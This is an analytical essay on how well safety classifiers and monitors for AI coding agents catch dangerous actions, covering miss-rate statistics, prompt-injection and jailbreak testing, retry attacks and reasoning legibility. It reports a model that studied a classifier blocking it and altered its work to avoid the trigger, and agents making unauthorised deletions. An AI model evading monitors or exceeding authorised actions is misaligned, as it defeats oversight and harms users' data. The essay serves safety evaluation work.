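The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information with longer reasoning and can overrule the block.

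| | False alarms | Misses, unauthorised actions | Misses, data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions that the quick check has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the slower check prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one extra dangerous action. Most developers would probably accept that trade if the dangerous action deleted an old branch of their code. The trade looks worse if the action could wipe a customer database, especially since Claude usually only has to try again after a false alarm.

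In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action. It recommended the mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the checks. Less than five months later, it announced that auto mode would be the default. The classifier had improved by then, but Anthropic had also begun comparing it with what people actually catch when they click through prompts, rather than with careful review.

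### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Approving the prompt did no harm because only its text was different.

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

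| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester missed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing the testers with the classifier cuts the misses by 87%, from 910 to 116. Keeping both would cut them only slightly further, to 110, because the testers caught 5% of what the classifier missed.

If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. Their failures were therefore correlated, but only weakly (ρ in the joint-failure formula is about 0.09). Human review added little mainly because the testers caught few dangerous commands of any kind.

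Reviewing everything a second time would take many hours per catch at that rate. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a person spends five seconds on each prompt. A million prompts take about 1,400 hours and include 1,000 dangerous commands. The classifier misses about 110 of these, and the person catches about six of those, so each catch takes around 240 hours of review. That might be worth it if each catch saved a company's only copy of its data, but not if it saved a developer from restoring a few files.

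Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers may have had little reason to care. They were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if something broke. A developer would be more likely to notice a command that deletes a database they have spent two years building. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study also came from the company that wanted to change the default.

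Despite these weaknesses, the study strongly supports replacing habitual approval with the classifier. A developer working without the classifier would have to catch more than 89% of such commands to do better than it does, and people who approve 97% of prompts out of habit are unlikely to come close. The study provides much less evidence on whether a careful developer should stop checking, since one who caught half of what the classifier missed would reduce the 116 misses to 58.

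### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how harmful each one was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

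Serious harm was about 2.6 times as common with manual approval as with the classifier. The classifier also did better in the tester study, where the gap was larger and testers missed 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In March, Anthropic had told users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice did their most dangerous work under manual approval, so mistakes there were more likely to count as serious. This could explain some or all of the gap.

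The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each type, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would involve serious harm, even though the percentages favour auto mode. The rate of serious harm across all sessions, flagged or not, would be more informative, and assigning users to a mode at random would be better still.

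### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it protects, such as whether the code is public.

Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

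The results on unseen attacks show that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had received. But Apollo's attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Human reviewers didn't face the same attacks, so the test shows that the classifier improved but not how it compares with people.

Another outside test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

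This result is a weak test of the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without it, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. If that average covers the same three models, the classifier could have stopped only about two of the 2,160 attempts.

Attackers who can adjust their approach may also succeed much more often than the attacks in a fixed set of scenarios. Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August a researcher named Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60% to 80% of a handful of runs.

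### The 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. They tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove leftover files. The goal was always clear, but the user might not have said which items to touch or how much risk was acceptable. They then judged whether each of the 253 changes Claude tried to make went beyond what the user had authorised.

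According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised changes (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones.

Many of the misses happened because the classifier never checked the change. When the expected command wasn't available, Claude often got the same result by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses happened this way. The classifier checked the other 64 and allowed them. Even among the changes it checked, it missed 70%.

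The rest of the difference from Anthropic's 17% probably comes from which cases each test included. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they left out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues tested the classifier where it was already known to be weak, in deciding what the user had agreed to. They say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

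A developer's miss rate would depend on how many of the dangerous actions are ambiguous. If 10% are as ambiguous as those in the test and the rest resemble Anthropic's 52, the miss rate is about 23%. If half are that ambiguous, it is 49%.

Ambiguous requests are also where human approval might be most valuable. Someone who asks Claude to "cancel my job" knows which job is theirs, while the classifier has to work it out from the conversation. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands on projects they had no stake in, so the study didn't measure this advantage. Ji and colleagues didn't measure it either, because they didn't test human reviewers. In these cases, people might catch far more than 5% of the classifier's misses if they read the approval prompt.

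### Harm that isn't visible in the command

Sometimes neither a person nor the classifier can tell from a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that rebuilds a project after clearing out old files. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another the same command deletes the source code, because its instructions are in a separate file.

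Auto mode and several other systems were tested on 682 tasks that could end in harm, such as leaked passwords or deleted data. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On another 102 tasks, where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%.

These results, published in October, are the best independent evidence on auto mode since it became the default, but they don't measure the product as most people use it. The agent was a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and the classifier was an OpenAI model. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which may explain some of the difference.

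In some runs, Wu and colleagues kept Claude Code and both models the same and changed only the check, which makes the comparison fairer. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports what changed, and another model decides whether to keep the result. With Caper, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the larger set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the set with hidden harm. Caper also blocked fewer harmless commands. In one case, auto mode allowed a requested database update that also deleted three tables. Caper detected that the database had shrunk and blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and completed the update safely.

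Adding human approval to auto mode might do little about hidden harm, because the person would be reading much the same text as the classifier. A safeguard that checks effects has different weaknesses. For example, Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, and an attacker might write a tool that behaves well until it detects that it is running outside such a copy.

Two recent accidents involved hidden effects of this kind. In August, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing a script meant to prevent such deletions, because the test and the clean-up step used the same variable name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. In September, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 working files after following folders that looked like copies but pointed to the originals, according to TechRadar's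 *I broke something*.

It isn't clear whether auto mode was on in either case, so neither accident should count against the classifier. A person could easily have approved both commands. A recent backup would have limited the damage whether a person or the classifier had approved them.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent, in April, but kept more of the existing protection. By default, Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits. In Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent, instead of the user, gives or refuses that approval.

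*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asked to leave it for the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those requests and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

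The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex went too far, and 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection attacks in three categories. Its 9.7% miss rate on the first test is close to the 11% for Claude Code's classifier in the tester study, but the two companies used different cases, so this doesn't show that the products are equally safe. The Trajectory Labs test used the same scenarios for both, and 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with none against Claude in auto mode. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its safeguards, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review stopped many more attacks than Claude's classifier had the chance to stop. Anthropic paid for the test, and notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

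Keeping the sandbox leaves fewer decisions to the reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since Codex gets no new access to files or the internet without approval. However, Auto-review doesn't check anything Codex does inside the sandbox, including deleting files it has permission to change. In March, Anthropic recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment, but auto mode doesn't require one.

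Trębacz and colleagues also argue that frequent prompts make people careless or push them to turn off the protection. They don't report how many dangerous actions users had been catching, so we can't tell from OpenAI's figures how much safety it gained or lost by replacing their approval with a classifier. Anthropic did try to answer that question, though its study has faults.

### More work for the agent

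With the error rates from the tester study, Claude would have to attempt about 7.8 times as many dangerous actions (910 divided by 116) before the gain from the swap disappeared. Auto mode was partly meant to let Claude do more work, so some increase is likely.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This doesn't necessarily wipe out the gain, because it mostly means that Claude asks less often. Claude could be attempting no more dangerous actions than before. Anthropic also reports that people using auto mode at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous actions grew by the same 25%, nearly all of the gain would remain.

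Some people have increased their use much more. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A developer who goes from one session to four over an eight-hour day, and leaves one running for seven hours overnight, has almost five times as much agent time. Leaving all four running overnight raises that to 7.5 times. If dangerous actions rise in proportion, the first case erases most of the safety gain and the second erases nearly all of it.

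The margin is also smaller for developers who reviewed carefully. A developer who caught 60% of dangerous commands would lose the whole gain from switching to the classifier if the agent attempted about 3.6 times as many.

Developers can keep human review for the actions where a mistake would be worst. The Nuro engineer checks code reviews himself before Claude sends them to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand.

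This could greatly reduce the review time needed to catch each mistake. Suppose 1% of the million commands account for half of the classifier's 110 misses. A person who spends 30 seconds on each of those 10,000 commands, and catches half of the dangerous ones the classifier would miss, needs about three hours per catch instead of 240. The person is also less likely to get tired of reading prompts when there are so few.

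Claude Code's "ask" rules can require approval for particular commands while auto mode handles the rest, but the developer has to write them carefully. A rule requiring approval for commands that start with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, won't apply to the same upload if Claude puts an option between the two words. For a firmer check, Anthropic recommends a separate script that inspects the full text of the command.

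## Whether a measured miss rate holds in use

Tests of Claude Code's classifier have produced miss rates of 7%, 11%, 17% and 81%, depending mostly on who chose the cases. The AI firm has only one figure for its filter, 10%, and is thinking of running without reviewers for years based on it. The miss rate in use could differ because the test was small, people try more than once, they look for whatever the filter misses, or something has changed since the test.

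### What a small test can show

Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed nine. A different 52 cases would probably have given a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests, is roughly 8% to 30%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 8% would miss nine or more of 52 cases only about 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would miss nine or fewer only about 3% of the time.

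The next table gives the range for three possible tests of the firm's filter, each with a measured miss rate of 10%.

| Harmful requests in the test | Missed | 95% range for the true miss rate | Harmful requests that get through, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% | 25 to 4,450 |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% | 490 to 1,760 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% | 820 to 1,200 |

If the firm only has to do better than its old reviewers, who miss 50%, ten test requests are just about enough. If it has to stay under a limit of 1,200 harmful requests a year, it needs around 1,000 test requests.

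A filter that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 tests without a miss, the true rate could still be about 3%.

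Trajectory Labs ran 720 attacks on each Claude model in auto mode, and all of them failed, which gives an upper limit on the attack success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the attacks covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the nine repeat runs add very little information, and the limit is closer to 3/72, or about 4%.

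Results can cluster this way in practice. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, describes attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its screen. The attacker tried each of 14 scenarios 200 times and succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All the successes came from one scenario, in which the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If Anthropic had left that scenario out, it would have recorded no successes in 2,600 attempts, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 0.1%, well below the 0.54% measured across all 14 scenarios.

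### People who try again

A miss rate normally describes a single attempt. If a filter has a miss rate of m, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a 1% miss rate and 100 attempts, this is 63%.

The firm's 10,000 harmful requests could come from 10,000 people who each try once, or from 1,000 people who each try ten times. About 1,000 requests get past the filter either way. But the filter stops 90% of the people who try once and only 35% of those who try ten times, because the other 65% get at least one answer. If one answer is all they need, the filter is much less useful than its miss rate suggests.

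Anthropic's 2026 system cards include prompt injection tests with repeated attempts. The last column below shows what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, attacks from a red-teaming competition | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
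| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios after 200 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% of scenarios after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with added safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% of scenarios after 200 | Nearly 100% |

Retrying helps attackers a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, because in some scenarios no attempt succeeds. The last two rows, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, are the most useful for a firm deciding how far to trust a filter. The added safeguards cut an attacker's chance of success by almost half for one attempt but by only about a quarter over 200 attempts, so a firm that measured only single attempts would overrate them.

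These tests are harsh because Anthropic lets the attacker optimise directly against the test scenarios. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, where attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection each time they try.

An attacker who plants one prompt injection can get many attempts from it without doing anything more. Anthropic points out that a single hostile text on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.2% of the time, it compromises about 20 of them.

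Some testers measure the time an attack takes instead of the share of attempts that succeed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute compared the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer nearly any harmful request. Finding one took them about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one.

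That is a large improvement, but an attacker has to do the work only once. At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, well within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues assume for a novice. If the expert publishes the method, anyone can use it for free until the developer fixes the weakness.

### Attackers look for the gaps

A confidence interval accounts for luck in which cases a tester drew, but it holds only if real cases come from the same mix, which attackers try to change.

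The earlier filter that misses 1% of easy requests and 91% of hard ones misses 10% overall only while a tenth of requests are hard. Once people learn which requests get through, they send more of them. If half of all requests are hard, the filter misses 46%, and if about 54% are hard, it is no better than the reviewers. If the firm repeated its original test, it would measure 10% again because the filter hasn't changed.

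In an earlier computer-use test, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack when it reasoned at length before acting. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan, a security company, to develop a stronger attacker. The same model failed on 28% of that attacker's single attempts, and in 78.6% of scenarios it failed at least once within 200 attempts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which both system cards cite, examined 12 published defences and found the same problem. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

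An AI agent can also look for gaps in a filter when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic reports that after a classifier wrongly blocked an unfinished version of Opus 5, the model ran the classifier, worked out what was triggering the block, and changed its work to avoid the trigger. Anthropic found attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but a model that does this well could make a filter's average miss rate as misleading for accidents as it is for attacks.

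### Is 99% a failing grade?

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks a filter with a known miss rate is the wrong kind of protection against attackers. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

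Willison (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types something into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from the commands. People often tell Willison that no security fix works 100% of the time. He replies that parameterised queries do when programmers apply them correctly, and that if he makes a mistake he can correct it and be fully protected again.

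Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix like the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. He therefore advises developers to use ordinary software, rather than another AI model, to limit what the system can do. For example, a system reading a stranger's email should have no more access than the stranger would. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

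CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that Willison praises, applies such limits. One model plans the task using only the user's instructions, and a second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted material. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from. If an email address came from an untrusted message, the software can refuse to send anything to it or ask the user first.

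The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this brings back the problem of people approving prompts without reading them. Users also have to write and maintain the rules.

Fixed rules can also fail in other ways. The isolation in Anthropic's hacking exercises failed because of a misunderstanding about the network. Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, a running collection from his blog, describes a rule that limited which web addresses Claude could visit. A researcher found that the rule allowed a kind of address it should have blocked, and Anthropic closed the gap. Willison can fairly say that this is how a security fix should work. But a firm can't assume a miss rate of zero just because a safeguard uses rules, since there may be gaps that nobody has reported.

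Willison goes further in *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), saying that using AI to detect prompt injection isn't a useful defence unless it is fully reliable. That seems too strong. A filter that stops 99% of attacks from people who try once and give up prevents a lot of harm, even if it does little against a determined expert. In August 2026, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, although he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

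Willison's argument is more convincing as a reason to keep other safeguards. He reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.05% on the success rate. Yet in a different setting, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded against the same model on 17.8% of single attempts. Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

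### Delay, detection and bans

The usual reply is that attackers pay for their failures. Suppose a filter misses 1% of a user's harmful requests, and each request it blocks has a 20% chance of getting the user's account banned. If the user keeps trying until either a request gets through or the account is gone, the chance of success is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.048

or about 5%. Without bans, someone with unlimited patience would eventually succeed.

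This depends on it being hard for users to open new accounts. Somebody who can open 20 accounts has a 63% chance of success, the same as somebody with 100 unrestricted attempts on one account. Identity checks can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the filter.

Bans also affect honest users. If the filter blocks 1% of harmless requests and each block carries the same 20% chance of a ban, an honest user who sends 100 requests has an 18% chance of losing the account. A firm would need a more careful procedure, probably with people checking the doubtful cases. It may need some of its reviewers to make the filter work as described in the reply.

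Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. People review the worst incidents before the developer reports anyone to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of successful attacks, updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and buys attack methods on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. A filter then only has to hold long enough for the developer to notice an attack and respond.

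Bans work less well against prompt injection, because the attacker may have no account with the company and can leave hostile text where an agent will find it. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a record of an agent's failed actions could still reveal one early. But someone has to check the record, and it won't show attempts an attacker made on a private copy of the system.

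### When the threat changes

On 13 May 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that people fully vaccinated against COVID-19 could stop wearing masks in most indoor places. The vaccines were a partial safeguard, and researchers had measured their effectiveness unusually well, in large trials and then in ordinary use. But on 27 July, the CDC advised vaccinated people to wear masks again in indoor public places where transmission was substantial or high.

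In between, the Delta variant had grown from a small share of American infections to the great majority. It spread more easily, which increased exposure, and the vaccines were less effective at preventing infection with it. In a July outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, 74% of the 469 cases among state residents were in fully vaccinated people. That share was high partly because most people in the state had been vaccinated, and the vaccines still gave strong protection against severe illness. But tests found similar amounts of virus in infected people whether or not they were vaccinated, which suggested that both groups could pass it on.

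The May decision was reasonable on the evidence available, but that evidence came mostly from earlier variants. The CDC could correct it within weeks because it was tracking the virus. It recommended masks again only in areas with at least 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. It had warned in May that the advice might change, but hadn't set a threshold in advance for bringing masks back.

An AI firm may have less warning than health officials do, because a new way past a filter can spread online in an afternoon, while a new virus variant takes weeks to spread through a country.

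### When the model changes

AI developers can also change a safeguard's miss rate by replacing the model it monitors. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitors to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model will do. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

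Anthropic found that Opus 5's reasoning was unfaithful (it gave a false picture of what the model was doing) less often than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but illegible more often. A monitor could therefore catch some problems more often and others less often after a company upgrades to Opus 5.

Suppose a firm's monitor misses 10% of 10,000 harmful actions a year. The firm then adopts a new model whose reasoning is much harder to read, and the monitor misses 20% of the same number. Missed actions double from 1,000 to 2,000, but alarms fall from 9,000 to 8,000. Anyone watching only the alarms might conclude that the new model behaves better.

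How much a filter on incoming text helps can also depend on the model it protects. Anthropic uses automated checks called probes to inspect what an agent reads for hostile instructions. In its coding tests, adding the probes cut attack success from 7.03% to 2.09% for Opus 4.8, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that an earlier set of safeguards for web browsing cut attack success by about a fifth for Claude Sonnet 4 and by only a twentieth for Opus 4.5. The probes may add little to a model that already resists the attacks they detect. Some of the variation could also be chance, since the successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios.

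Developers also adjust the filters. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in real use fell to a fifteenth of their former rate, while successful attacks rose from one of 389 test scenarios to three. Two extra scenarios are too few to establish that the miss rate rose, and most users would welcome the change. But a firm that had dropped its reviewers because of the old filter's miss rate would need to test the new filter before relying on it.

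### What would make the rate usable

The firm should have outsiders test the filter on unseen cases, as Apollo and Trajectory Labs did for Claude Code. The testers also need time to adapt to the system. Anthropic notes that Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models compared. The test therefore showed how well the newer models resisted unfamiliar attacks, but not how well they would resist an attacker who had studied them.

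The result should include the number of distinct scenarios, the number of attempts at each, and the confidence interval. The firm can then base its decision on the upper end of the interval. If the filter missed ten of 100 test requests, the firm should check whether it could accept 1,760 harmful requests getting through each year, not just 1,000.

After dropping review, the firm can plant 100 known harmful requests among the real ones each month and count how many the filter misses. If the true miss rate is still 10%, the filter will usually miss between 5 and 15. The firm could commit in advance to bringing back the reviewers whenever the filter misses 17 or more. If the rate were still 10%, that would happen by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. If the rate doubled to 20%, the firm would have an 81% chance of noticing in the first month and a 96% chance within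 two.

The firm must update the planted requests as attacks change, or it will keep measuring how well its filter handles old attacks. It could get new requests from outside testers and from people it pays to report weaknesses. It should also run the test before every change to the model or filter, and restore review immediately if an attack that defeats the filter becomes public.

A rule for restoring review is useful only if the firm can carry it out. If the miss rate doubles and the firm needs six months to hire and train reviewers, about 500 extra harmful requests will get through before the reviewers start. If the firm keeps a small team that it can expand within a month, about 83 will get through.

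## Opening access because a filter exists

With Claude Code, a classifier took over approvals from people who approved nearly everything. Companies also rely on filters when they relax controls that were working well, such as a rule that only vetted organisations may use a model, or a ban on certain content. The company then accepts more risk in return for a more useful service, and the filter limits the added risk.

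Suppose the AI firm has a second model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. It gives 50 vetted partners access to this model without a filter, and thieves using stolen partner accounts make 10 harmful requests a year. Opening the model to the public would bring another 10,000 a year. The firm has a filter that misses 1% of them.

| Who can use the model | Harmful requests a year | Get through |
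|---|---|---|
| Partners only, without a filter | 10 | 10 |
| Partners and the public, without a filter | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| Partners without a filter, the public with one | 10,010 | 110 |

The filter stops 99% of the public's harmful requests, yet eleven times as many get through as before. Even with a miss rate of 0.1%, the number would double. The firm therefore can't pass a test that requires it to be no worse than before. It has to show that the harm stays below a fixed limit, or that opening the model is worth the extra harm. From the expected-harm formula, opening is worth it when

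B > E × m × (D − d)

B is the yearly benefit of opening the model, E is the number of new harmful attempts per year, and m is the filter's miss rate, so E × m attempts get through each year. D is the average damage when an attempt gets through, and d is the damage the same person would have done with other tools. The benefit outweighs the added damage when B > E × m × (D − d). If B is $500 million and 100 attempts get through each year, the firm should open the model as long as each of those attempts adds less than $5 million of damage on average.

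Some of the benefit of opening access may be better safety, because a model that finds weaknesses also helps people fix them. But vetted partners can provide much of this without public access. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year to harden Firefox, and one of its engineers says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The extra benefit of public access comes from people who couldn't become partners.

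### Claude Fable 5 goes public

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. Anthropic said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The restriction was meant to limit misuse. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for a Windows weakness that was already public.

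On 9 June, Anthropic decided its safeguards were now robust enough and released a newer model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's condition for a public release had been that its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", which is hard for anyone else to check because it doesn't include a number.

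Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. When a classifier flags a request, an older public model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This fallback makes false alarms cheaper, so Anthropic can afford more of them. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it prevents p × (D − d) of expected damage, where d is now the damage possible with the older model. Blocking also costs (1 − p) × c, where c is the cost to an honest user. The company should block when

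p > c / (c + D − d)

If D − d is $10,000 and a refusal costs an honest user $10, the company should block any request with more than about a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If a slightly worse answer from the older model costs the user only $2, the cutoff falls to about one in 5,000.

Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin catches some harmful requests that look a little safer than they are, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. It doesn't help much against a universal jailbreak or a harmful request disguised as completely ordinary.

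Anthropic's main evidence for the launch came from people trying to break the classifiers. Outsiders paid to find weaknesses found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside organisations hadn't found one either, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Fable 5 complied with none of another partner's harmful single-turn requests, some of which used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

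If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, then by the rule of three the average time to find a universal jailbreak would be at least about 330 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost roughly $67,000, which is more than twice what Clymer and colleagues assume a novice can spend but very little for a government or a large criminal group. A skilled team might also need much less time than the average bounty hunter, as the institute's quick progress suggests.

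Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore also began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

### Export controls after a bypass

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

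According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

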